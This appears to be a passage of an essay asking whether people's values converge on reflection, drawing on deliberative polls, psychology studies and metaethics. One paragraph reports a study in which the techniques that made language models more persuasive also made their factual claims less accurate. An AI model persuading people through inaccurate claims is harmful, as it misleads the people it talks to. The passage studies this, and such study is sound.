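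Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, avoided this problem by running experiments within surveys. He gave some Americans, chosen at random, a fact about a policy, such as whether the crime rate was rising or falling or how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, and compared their opinions with those of people who hadn't received it. The facts significantly changed opinions, most of all among people who already knew the most about politics. So at least some policy opinions depend on factual mistakes, even among people with high general political knowledge. But Gilens measured opinions about spending and crime, and someone who no longer wants to cut foreign aid after learning how small it is probably hasn't changed her values.

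Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the statistical method with actual deliberation, using the same respondents. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects people's opinions in several policy areas. This mildly supports the models, though the two methods could still give different results for how information would change a particular person's opinions.

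The models' results also change from decade to decade. In *Do We Live in a “Post-Truth” Era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij tracked the gap between Americans' actual opinions and their estimated informed opinions, and found that it had shrunk over time for party preference and for issues including immigration, gun laws and adoption by same-sex couples. The uninformed may have caught up, or the informed may have become more partisan. Either way, these models can only show what the best-informed people of a particular period thought, which may differ greatly from what those people would value after reflection.

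### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants meet to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. The organisers then survey them again. Participants don't have to reach a joint decision, as a jury does, and they give their final answers in confidence.

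The best-known American example is "America in One Room", described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 policy proposals before and after the event, from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor"). Another 844 voters who did not attend answered the same questions at about the same times.

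The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats began at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most of the other members of each party who took a position leaned towards their own party's end. After the weekend, Democrats and Republicans were closer together on 22 of the 26, and significantly closer (or newly on the same side) on 19. Voters who stayed at home hardly changed their minds.

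These counts don't measure how much disagreement remained. The average gap between the parties across the 26 proposals, calculated from Fishkin and colleagues' figures, fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, so more than three quarters of it remained.

| Subject | Polarised proposals | Average gap before | Average gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 34% |
| Environment | 6 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 9% |
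| Economy and taxes | 7 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 26% |
| Health care | 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 26% |
| Foreign policy | 3 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 23% |
| All | 26 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 23% |

A 23% reduction in four days is large for a dispute that has lasted for years. We can't tell what would happen over a longer period. If every further weekend removed the same fraction of the remaining gap, about 7% of the original gap would be left after ten. But the first weekend might have removed all the disagreement that came from ignorance of the other side's arguments, in which case nine more would not narrow the gap further. We can't distinguish these possibilities with one measurement before and one after. We would need several measurements during a much longer process.

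The parties usually came closer, but on 19 of the 26 proposals their averages moved in the same direction rather than toward each other (though some of the movements were tiny). In those cases, the gap shrank when the party that started further behind in that direction moved more. For example, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. A proposal to give every newborn a government bond that would mature when the child turned 18 lost support in both parties, falling from 62% to 21% among Democrats and from 15% to 5% among Republicans.

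The results suggest that members of both parties found some of the same arguments persuasive, because if participants had only been compromising out of politeness, each party would have moved towards the other. Both parties could also have responded to the same slant in the materials or the experts. That slant would have to fit neither party, since opinion moved left on immigration and right on several economic proposals, but experts as a class may well have such views.

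People who began at 0 or 10 came closer together on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement would be expected without any deliberation, because someone who starts at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards, and some people would give a milder answer the second time anyway. Fishkin and colleagues therefore compared them with people at the same extremes who had stayed at home, and the difference between the groups was significant on every proposal. Among those who began by strongly supporting the bonds, average support fell from 10 to 4.6, so some people who gave the strongest possible answer weren't firmly attached to it.

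The parties moved apart on a few proposals, including the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investments in infrastructure and renewable energy. Democrats became slightly less keen on it and Republicans more hostile. The parties came significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that hadn't been extremely polarised. The researchers had expected deliberation to help most where people had heard only one side, and it is reasonable to think such disputes involve more misunderstanding that deliberation could clear up.

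### What the participants changed their minds about

The Dallas questionnaires measured opinions about policy, so it is hard to know whether anyone's values changed. A Republican who stopped wanting to admit fewer refugees might have learned something about how the government screens them, or he might have come to care more about foreigners, and his answers would be the same either way. The sample contained no undocumented immigrants, but many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. Hearing such a story might correct a false belief, or make someone feel the force of a consideration he had always accepted in the abstract.

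Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier deliberative polls, people who only received information changed their opinions very little. This suggests that the discussion itself contributed a lot, through arguments or through contact with other participants. The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with Gilens's results, because a single surprising fact about foreign aid is easier to absorb than a booklet of arguments, and people may read the booklet more carefully if they expect to defend their views to a stranger.

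Spending time together certainly made the two sides like each other more. On a "thermometer" from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. People may have softened their opinions because they had come to like those who disagreed with them. That would still be good news for Anna. As in the earlier example, if Ben is the one choosing, giving even a little weight to what Anna wants can greatly increase her share of value.

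It is less clear how long the changes lasted. Fishkin and colleagues say that some effects faded while others, such as voting intentions, remained more than a year later. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, goes further and asks students why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found that participants voted differently from the control group about a year later, which they explain by a lasting increase in political engagement. The organisers also wrote in Persuasion, an online magazine, that participants overwhelmingly voted in line with their preferences after deliberation, and that later events on climate change and democratic reform showed similar patterns. The same article says that opinions on all 26 proposals depolarised significantly, but this is true only of the people who started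 at the extremes.

If opinions did drift back, the reason affects which views better indicate what participants would think after reflection. Their views at the end of the weekend are the better guide if they later forgot what they had learned, or returned to friends who would have disapproved of their new views. But they may instead have thought it over at home and decided that the group had swayed them too much, which would favor their later views. A follow-up survey could help to separate these explanations by asking people whether they remember the arguments and what they now think of them.

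### Agreeing about what the choice is

People can also come closer without agreeing more about which option is best. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean, 2013) distinguishes substantive agreement, in which people want the same option, from meta-agreement, in which they see the options as lying along the same line.

Suppose the law on euthanasia could be a ban, a narrow law for dying patients or a wide law for any competent adult. These options form a line from strict to permissive. A person's preferences are single-peaked on this line if she has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it on either side. Anna ranks the options wide, narrow, ban. Ben, who has softened a little, ranks them narrow, ban, wide. Both rankings are single-peaked. Cara ranks them ban, wide, narrow because she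 thinks a narrow law is an unprincipled muddle, so her preferences are not single-peaked.

If the three of them vote on the options in pairs, the wide law beats the narrow one, the narrow one beats the ban, and the ban beats the wide one, so no option beats both of the others. Suppose Cara then comes to see the issue as how many deaths the law permits, and ranks the narrow law above the wide one. The narrow law now beats both alternatives, although nobody has changed their favourite.

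List and his colleagues tested for this using participants' rankings before and after several deliberative polls. The largest group of participants whose preferences were all single-peaked on the same line tended to grow after deliberation. It grew more for issues that had received little public attention, and more among people who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Substantive agreement did not generally increase. Participants were again ranking policies, so the results don't directly measure their values.

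This convergence is modest but useful. Before the discussion, Cara's second choice was the law furthest from her first, which Anna would have had trouble guessing. Afterwards, anyone who knew Cara's favourite and the shared line could predict more of her ranking. People who disagree about the best outcome can then at least find compromises that most of them would accept.

### When discussion drives groups apart

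Psychologists are just as familiar with the opposite result. When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they often end up leaning further in that direction, an effect called group polarisation. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied about 60 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Participants met in small groups with others from their own city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members of each group came to agree with each other more, but the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities.

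Cass Sunstein, one of the researchers, gives two explanations. Fishkin and colleagues discuss them as a reason to have expected the opposite of what happened in Dallas. The first is that people hear an unbalanced set of arguments. If six opponents of euthanasia each know two arguments against it that the others haven't heard, and all know the same single argument for it, then after sharing them each will know twelve arguments against and still only one in favour. They could weigh every argument fairly and still become more opposed, if they forgot that the group was unrepresentative. The second explanation is social comparison, in which people adjust their views to keep their standing in the group.

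The Dallas organisers designed the event to weaken both effects. They mixed the parties, supplied arguments on each side, trained moderators to hide their opinions and never asked for a show of hands. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, but they do show that what people would think after discussing an issue depends on whom they discuss it with. Anyone who specifies a reflection procedure must choose who deliberates together, and a liberal who would trust the Boulder discussions might not trust the ones in Colorado Springs.

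More recently, *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested a language model as a mediator with more than 5,700 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a question of public policy. The model drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would endorse, then revised them in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the members of a group held more similar views afterwards. The study measured policy opinions and approval of a text. Two people can approve the same text because it is vague about what divides them, so approval alone is weak evidence that their values have converged.

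A model may also change people's minds by giving them bad reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models, and checked the models' factual claims. The techniques that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. If a group converged after talking to such a model, we would have to check what the model had told them before treating their agreement as a product of reflection.

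### Reading reasons and taking classes

People do most of their thinking about values alone or while reading. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, Stanley and colleagues (2018) had participants choose between two options in moral dilemmas, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then choose again. People who read only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was small. Most people kept their first choice whichever reasons they read. Participants also rated the reasons on their own side as better. The study measured judgements about particular acts, so it bears more directly on values than the research on policy does.

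These results are weak evidence that reasons hardly matter. Both options in each dilemma had obvious arguments in their favour, and participants had probably thought of the main ones before they first answered, so we can't infer much from the results about what a new argument would do. The biased ratings are more worrying, since someone who rates her own side's arguments too highly could reflect for years without changing her views much.

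Students who take a class seem to change their views more. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video and attended a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

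The receipts make this unusually good evidence, because few students would change their lunch to please a researcher if they didn't know the researcher would see the bill. But people can change without coming to agree, and here the class made the students disagree more. Two students picked at random from the group that studied charity would give different answers about whether eating factory-farmed meat is unethical 41% of the time, compared with 49% in the group that studied meat. If further classes persuaded the rest, disagreement would eventually fall again. It would stay high if the class had already persuaded the students who were open to the argument and the others remained unmoved.

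The students may have changed a value, such as how much they care about an animal's pain, or learned facts about farms. The article and discussion included both kinds of argument, and the researchers say it is unclear which part of the teaching had the effect.

### Whether better reasoners agree more

If reflection brings people together by removing errors, people who reason well should agree more than people who reason badly. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, reported nearly the opposite. They gave 1,111 Americans a table of invented results and asked what it showed. In one version, 223 people who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream looks effective because 223 is the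 largest number. In another version, the same numbers described crime in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the gun ban question, their advantage was large mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the answers of liberals and conservatives with high numerical ability were further apart than those of liberals and conservatives with low ability. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people who reason well use that skill to protect their political group's views.

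The finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a much larger US probability sample. Even the original pattern need not be a sign of bias. Someone who already has good evidence that gun bans fail has reason to double-check a table that seems to show they work, and she will find the mistake if she can do the sums. All of this research also concerns how people interpret facts, so it gives us little reason to expect better reasoners to have more divided values, and no reason to expect them to have more similar ones.

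### The disagreement among philosophers

Professional philosophers have spent longer on moral questions than almost anyone, and, as Leiter pointed out, they still disagree. David Bourget and David Chalmers measured this disagreement in a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, mostly from English-speaking countries, published as *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Among the main theories of right action, about 32% of respondents accepted or leaned towards deontology (the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences), 31% towards consequentialism and 37% towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Respondents could choose more than one.

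Philosophers agreed more about cases than about theories. About 63% would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and only 13% would not. Only 22% would push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and 56% would not. About 77% would refuse to enter an experience machine, and 13% would enter. So philosophers would act more alike in the cases they discuss than their division over theories suggests, though their views could still separate in unfamiliar cases, like Alexander's train lines. And if the 13% who said they would enter the machine meant it, reflection hasn't removed the difference that Carlsmith noticed among his friends.

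Some of the disagreement seems to be noise. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers and other academics several versions of the trolley problem in different orders. They also described a choice between public health programmes either by how many people would live or by how many would die. The order and wording changed the philosophers' answers at least as much as other academics'. The effects were no smaller when people had to wait and think before answering, or among philosophers who said they were experts on these issues or already had a stable opinion.

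Suppose 70% of philosophers approve of diverting the trolley when they see that case first, and 50% when they see it last. Then at least a fifth of them would answer differently depending on the order, so their disagreement with colleagues about the case can't be fundamental. A survey that asks each philosopher once counts this variation within a person as variation between people. But many people feel torn about the cases in these experiments, so we shouldn't assume that a philosopher's view of factory farming or abortion changes as easily.

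Temperament might explain another part. Yaden and Anderson (2021), in *The Psychology of Philosophy*, gave 314 professional philosophers an earlier version of the survey along with psychological questionnaires. They found little or no sign that broad personality traits or demographics predicted philosophical views, but some narrower characteristics did. Philosophers more interested in numbers were more likely to be consequentialists, and those who had used psychedelics or marijuana were more likely to think that morality depends on people's attitudes. These associations don't show which came first, or that anyone is mistaken. An interest in numbers could make a person overrate whatever she can add up, or it could help her see why adding it up matters.

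Selection effects complicate all of this. Universities reward philosophers for original arguments, and a student who finds the standard view obviously right has less reason to write a thesis about it. Bourget and Chalmers also chose survey questions that philosophers still dispute, and didn't ask whether slavery is wrong. Their survey would therefore make the field look divided even if it had settled many other questions.

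We don't have the study we most need to tell whether philosophical reflection brings people's views together. It would ask the same people about the same cases before their training and many years later, and compare them with similar people who went into other work. Without it, we can't tell whether philosophers' present disagreement is what remains of a much larger one, or whether their training created it by giving them theories to defend. The order effects make it unlikely that all of the disagreement is fundamental, but much of it still could be. Someone choosing a proxy may only need to know that decades of professional training don't reliably produce agreement, even among people who have read the same books.

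## Would fully informed and rational people agree?

Moral philosophers still disagree after decades of training, but they have ordinary biases and only one lifetime to think. Some have tried to work out what people without these limits would value. Nobody can observe such people, so the arguments depend on what we mean by "rational" and "reason", and on imaginary characters used to test those meanings.

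The definition of "rational" can settle whether fully informed and rational people would agree. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, notes that we could refuse to count anyone as having deliberated properly until she reached the approved conclusions. Everyone who deliberated properly would then agree, but we would have learned nothing about whether deliberation makes people's values more similar. To test that, we need to define proper deliberation as a procedure that we can describe without mentioning its results, such as learning the relevant facts and removing inconsistencies. Philosophers call this a procedural account of rationality, while a substantive account also requires a rational person to want the right things.

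### Ideal observers

An ideal observer is an imaginary judge whose reactions settle what is right and wrong. The best-known modern version comes from Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). His observer knows every fact that isn't itself ethical and can vividly imagine all of them at once. She has no personal stake in the matter and no special feelings about particular people. She is consistent and otherwise a normal person. On this view, calling an act wrong means roughly that any ideal observer would disapprove of it.

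Anna and Ben are therefore making claims about the same judges when they argue about euthanasia. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory as a way to explain how people and communities can genuinely disagree, rather than each describing their own attitudes. But if half of all ideal observers would disapprove of euthanasia and half would approve, Ben would be mistaken in calling it wrong and Anna would be mistaken in calling it right.

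Richard Brandt replied to Firth in 1955 that ideal observers may differ. Firth's conditions don't obviously remove the effects of temperament and upbringing. Two observers could know exactly how frightened a dying patient is and what a lethal injection would do, yet one might be more troubled by the patient's fear and the other by the killing.

The requirement that observers be normal in other respects could prevent this, depending on how much variation counts as normal. If every observer has the same ordinary temperament, they will probably agree, but only because we assumed that similarity from the start. If they can vary as much as normal people do, nothing guarantees that they will agree. Campbell (2018) adds benevolence to the observer's traits, which excludes judges who enjoy cruelty. But this requirement excludes them because of what they care about, so we can't attribute the remaining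 agreement to knowledge and consistency.

In the eighteenth century, Adam Smith proposed a more modest judge, the impartial spectator. People imagine him once they notice that the real spectators of their conduct are biased or badly informed. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, thinks this happens in two stages. A society first forms a spectator who applies its own standards fairly, and later a universal spectator who can judge those standards. The universal spectator considers everyone an act affects, so he forbids slavery and genocide everywhere, but he leaves a good deal to local custom. Smith thought that spending which looked miserly in a Polish nobleman would look extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam, and that each nation's manners generally suited its situation.

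So ideal observers might agree about some questions and not others. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe quotes, describes this as a position between extreme objectivism and extreme relativism. Partial agreement seems more plausible than complete agreement, but it would be less useful to Anna if she wanted someone else to choose for her. For example, a ban on slavery rules out some terrible uses of resources without settling which of the permitted uses is best.

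Even if all ideal observers agreed, ordinary people might not agree after reflection. An observer with no personal stake and no special feelings for anyone has no self-referring values. Anna might accept a reflection procedure that gave her all the facts, but reject one that made her care no more about her daughter than about other children. If so, we could not infer from the ideal observers' verdict what she would value after reflection.

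### Whether talk of reasons presupposes agreement

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), argued for convergence in what people would want. As Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, explains, Smith wanted to reconcile two beliefs: that moral statements are objective, and that they motivate people, even though motivation depends on what each person happens to want. He did this by defining reasons in terms of the desires people would have if they were fully rational. His argument runs roughly as follows:

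1. A person has a reason to do something in her circumstances only if she would want herself to do it there if she were fully rational.
2. When two people argue about whether there is a reason to do something, they are talking about the same thing.
3. If fully rational people wanted different things, there would only be reasons-for-me and reasons-for-you, and the two people would be talking about different things.
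4. So there are reasons only if all fully rational people would want the same things.

Smith took most of his account of full rationality from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes using her imagination. Smith added that she isn't depressed or apathetic and wants her desires to be coherent and justified. These conditions don't require her to want any particular thing, so his claim is procedural.

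Smith didn't expect rational people to share their tastes. He prefers beer to wine, but he treats this as part of his circumstances, and a wine drinker can agree that she would have a reason to choose beer if she liked it better. Sobel uses a distinction of Allan Gibbard's to show how much agreement Smith's view still requires. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. He opposes cruelty even in an imagined case in which he wants to be cruel, so his opposition is an ideal. For Smith to be right, fully rational people would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and share all their ideals. These include personal ideals that nobody thinks morality requires, such as a man's wish to dress well even if he stops caring how he looks.

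Smith also has an unusual test for whether two people want the same thing. If Anna and Ben each want the larger slice of cake for themselves, their desires converge by his test because they have the same content from each person's point of view. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, examines a tension this creates in Smith's theory, since Smith believes that ideal desires converge but also accepts that parents have special reasons to care for their own children. Smith's conclusion is much less useful to anyone looking for a proxy, because two fully rational mothers could converge in his sense and still compete for one scholarship, each wanting it for her own child.

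Sobel rejects the third premise. Ben and Cara can argue about whether Anna has a reason to leave her job, and both will be talking about what Anna would want if she deliberated properly. There is a fact about this, as there is about how red wine affects her body, and nobody else's desires have to match hers. He concedes that his account may not allow for reasons that apply to every rational agent as such, and moral reasons may be of this kind, so the premise is more plausible for morality than for reasons in general. The conclusion is hard to accept in any case, because it implies that if fully rational beings didn't converge, Anna would have no reason to avoid pain or to choose the ice cream she likes.

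An argument about what people mean by "reason" also couldn't show that rational people would agree, because people might presuppose something false whenever they talk about reasons, as they did when they talked about witches. Smith therefore needs evidence that rational people would converge, and he relies mainly on the tendency of past moral arguments to end in agreement. Sobel doubts that the arguments caused the agreement. He also objects that they mostly took place among people who already shared words such as "cruel" and "brave". Such people agree about a lot before they start, so arguing may only reveal that agreement. Smith needs examples of radically different cultures coming to agree because of facts and logic. Even these would be only a start, because his claim covers all possible rational agents. Anna needs much less, since she will only have to trust actual people.

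In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his original theory's account of how we can criticise a person's basic desires, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

### Parfit's claim about moral beliefs

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit, a realist, made a similar prediction about beliefs. He claimed that nearly everyone would have similar beliefs about what we ought to do and what we have reason to want if they all knew the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood the arguments and considered them carefully, and if nothing distorted their judgement.

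Parfit needed this claim because he thought we recognise normative truths by intuition, somewhat as we recognise that a simple inference is valid. If people in ideal conditions had deeply conflicting intuitions, we could hardly be confident that ours were accurate. He accepted that strong evidence against convergence would count against his view, so his claim is riskier than if he had explained away every disagreement as a distortion.

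Parfit supported this claim partly by arguing that three rival moral traditions, once revised, lead to the same principles. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles that would make things go best if people generally followed them. Parfit described their supporters as climbing the same mountain from different sides. Susan Wolf, whose reply appears in the book, thinks the traditions capture different values and doubts that we need to unify them.

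Even if Parfit is right that the three theories coincide, Anna and Ben could both accept his combined theory and still disagree about which principles it supports, because that depends on what it means for things to go best. If Anna thinks only happiness matters and Ben also values knowledge, the theory will lead them to different principles. Parfit's claim is also about beliefs, and people who came to share those beliefs might not want to act on them.

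### Reasons that begin with what a person already wants

Smith borrowed his account of deliberation from Williams, who drew a very different conclusion from it. In *Internal and External Reasons*, Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that the family's claim is false unless sound deliberation could lead Owen from something he already cares about to a desire to enlist.

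His argument starts from the idea that if someone has a reason to act, it must be possible for him to act for that reason. The reason therefore has to connect with something that can move him. Williams thinks deliberation can make this connection only by starting from a person's existing motives, so two people with different motives might both deliberate perfectly and have reasons to do different things. He interprets deliberation broadly, so Owen could gain or lose desires by learning new facts or by vividly imagining a soldier's life.

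Realists such as Parfit think deliberation need not start from existing motives. In their view, a person who sees that an act will cause agony can recognise a reason not to do it, and that recognition alone can lead them to want to avoid it. Williams challenges them to explain why this change would be rational, and how it differs from a conversion that happens to follow an argument. This is hard to do without assuming that the person has recognised a reason, which is the point in dispute.

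If Williams is right, rationality doesn't guarantee that people's values will converge, but they may still converge. If everyone started out caring about the same things, sound deliberation might lead them all to the same values. His argument is therefore compatible with both the human-only hypothesis and the hypothesis that even humans would not agree.

### Caligula and other coherent eccentrics

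Kantians think rationality requires more than Williams allowed. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that a person who acts for reasons must regard her aims as worth pursuing. They are worth pursuing because she has chosen them, so she must value her capacity to choose, which Korsgaard calls her humanity. To be consistent, she must also value this capacity in everyone else. If this argument works, any rational agent, including an alien, is committed to respecting other people. All rational agents would then converge on this point, even though no moral truth exists independently of agents.

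Gibbard responded in 1999 by imagining a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants other people to suffer, knows all the facts, including what his victims feel, and has no conflicting aims. He values his own capacity to choose because it lets him do what he likes, and he sees nothing valuable in theirs. The example is meant to show that Korsgaard's last step fails. Valuing my own capacity doesn't seem to commit me to valuing yours, just as wanting my daughter to flourish doesn't commit me to wanting the same for yours. Korsgaard defends the step by arguing that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so we can't treat other people's reasons as noise. But Caligula understands his victims' pleas, and it is hard to see how he contradicts himself by ignoring them.

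Parfit had earlier imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational. If he was right, being informed and consistent isn't enough for full rationality.

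Sharon Street's reply, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), argues that "ideally coherent eccentrics", her name for people whose bizarre values survive any amount of reflection, seem less obviously mistaken once we imagine them in detail. If the man's preferences change at midnight, for instance, his Monday self has to plot against his Tuesday self, who will try to escape the operating table. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post criticising the paper, agrees that this change complicates the case. We may be reacting to the conflict between the two selves rather than to the indifference. Street concludes that what matters to a person depends on the values they happen to start with.

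*Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster 2017) develops the position Street calls Humean constructivism. On this view, a judgement about reasons is correct for a person if it survives scrutiny in light of all her values and the facts. Caligula is then right that he has a reason to torture people, although the rest of us have reasons to stop him. Hopster suggests that we shouldn't regard the most extreme eccentrics as moral agents. This preserves agreement among moral agents by excluding those who disagree, and it wouldn't help anyone living under Caligula's rule.

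### What a merely possible person tells us about actual people

If even one coherent Caligula is possible, knowledge and consistency don't force everyone to the same values. Gibbard only stipulates that his Caligula is coherent, so a Kantian can still claim that there is a hidden contradiction, but it is up to the Kantian to find it.

Even if such a Caligula is possible, we can't infer how many actual people are like him. He might be possible even if every human who has ever lived would give up cruelty after enough reflection. Many realists accept that he could exist but think he would be mistaken.

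He also matters for more ordinary disagreements, because he removes one reason to expect people to converge. If facts and consistency can't correct his cruelty, they may not be able to correct Ben's belief that murderers deserve to suffer either. If Ben did come to agree with Anna, it would be because he already had other values, such as mercy, that counted against that belief. In Hopster's example of this kind of change, Laura wants to order bluefin tuna until she learns that the species is endangered. She already believes that people shouldn't eat endangered species, so she changes her mind and comes to agree with Louis, a conservationist. The same fact wouldn't have changed her mind if she hadn't cared about species.

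If reason required particular values, reflection would lead everyone to them, whatever values they started with. If reflection only develops the values people already have, only people who start with similar enough values will converge. The human-only hypothesis requires nearly all humans to start close enough together to converge, while Caligula and most aliens start too far away. Reflection therefore has to be powerful enough to remove the differences between humans but too weak to remove the differences between humans and aliens. This could be true, but someone has to explain why the dividing line falls there and not between Anna and Ben.

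We can't tell from agreement among humans which kind of convergence we are seeing, because we would expect agreement under either. We would need to observe agents who started with very different values, as Sobel says of Smith's evidence. In a 2011 experiment by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, which Hopster describes, ordinary people tended to think that at least one party to a moral disagreement must be wrong when both came from their own culture. They were less inclined to think so when one came from a very different way of life, and even less inclined when one came from outer space. This suggests that many people don't expect moral standards to bind every possible agent, but it isn't evidence about what anyone would value after reflection.

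Street and Hopster expect human values to overlap a lot because of our shared evolutionary history. They compare the judgements people actually make with all the logically possible ones, such as the judgement that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Human values are very close together by that standard, but they could still differ too much for Anna to be satisfied with Ben's choices.

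People who start with similar views may also fail to agree after reflection. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a model in which every individual is certain to reach reflective equilibrium, and found that communities still had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it shows that people can each reach reflective equilibrium without agreeing.

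### Six positions and what they predict

In *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai listed views on whether there are facts about what to value, how to reflect and what is rational. His list is useful here because realism and antirealism each include positions with different implications for convergence. The table's right-hand column applies the three convergence hypotheses to his list.

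| Dai's alternative | Who would agree after reflection |
|---|---|
| 1. There are facts about what everyone should value, and most advanced civilisations discover them and come to share similar preferences | Nearly everyone, including aliens |
| 2. There are such facts and they motivate part of each mind, but other parts keep their own aims | Nearly everyone about some values, with personal values left over |
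| 3. There are no such facts, but there are facts about how to turn emotions and intuitions into consistent preferences | Humans, if they start close enough together |
| 4. There are no facts of either kind, but each person's reflection leads to one stable result that depends on her psychology | Humans, if their psychology is similar enough; otherwise nobody |
| 5. As in 4, except that one person could reach very different results depending on accidents such as the order of the arguments | Probably nobody, except by luck |
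| 6. There are no normative facts at all, even about what is rational | No prediction, since "fully rational" has no single meaning |

Only the first two alternatives give us a reason to expect agreement with aliens. Korsgaard's position isn't on the list, but it would also predict universal agreement, at least about respect for others. The human-only hypothesis fits most naturally with alternatives 3 and 4, which differ over whether a person can reflect in the wrong way. If there are facts about how to reflect, Anna could make a mistake and still reach a stable and satisfying result. If there aren't, the result is simply what she values. A shared method would remove one source of disagreement, but people who applied it to different emotions could still end up with different values.

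In the fifth case, Anna's values wouldn't even be a reliable proxy for the values she would have had if she had read the same books in a different order. Dai doesn't provide evidence for choosing among the alternatives, so we can't infer from the list how likely each kind of convergence is. The list does show that people's values might converge even if moral realism is false, or differ even if it is true.

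### A dilemma about realism and antirealism

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in an essay for Forethought that we shouldn't expect most people to converge on accurate moral views and act on them, whether or not moral realism is true. If moral truths exist, people may learn them without being motivated to act on them. If they don't exist, there is little reason to expect people to reach the same views.

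If moral realism is true, people could all discover the same moral truths, as they do in mathematics, but those truths needn't resemble anything people now want. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect them to seem weird and even alien to most of us. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must have some motivation not to do it. If they are right, people may choose not to learn truths that would make them act against their own interests, much as some of us avoid lectures about our duty to give to charity. If externalists are right that a person can believe an act is wrong and not care, everyone could accept the truth and carry on as before.

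Forethought gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after very long reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over strangers. Most people would buy the present anyway. They might not be persuaded even if their wiser selves came back to explain, just as we would struggle to convince a Sumerian priest of 2500 BCE that online privacy matters.

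This part of the argument depends on how far the moral truth is from what we already value. Many realists treat our considered judgements as evidence about morality, so they have some reason to expect the truth to resemble those judgements. If an argument concluded that agony is good, they would suspect the argument. The truth could still require far more than people want to give, for example by allowing no extra concern for one's own children. This seems the more realistic worry. Avoiding the truth may also be harder than Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, because people can't always tell which arguments to avoid before they know what they would learn from them.

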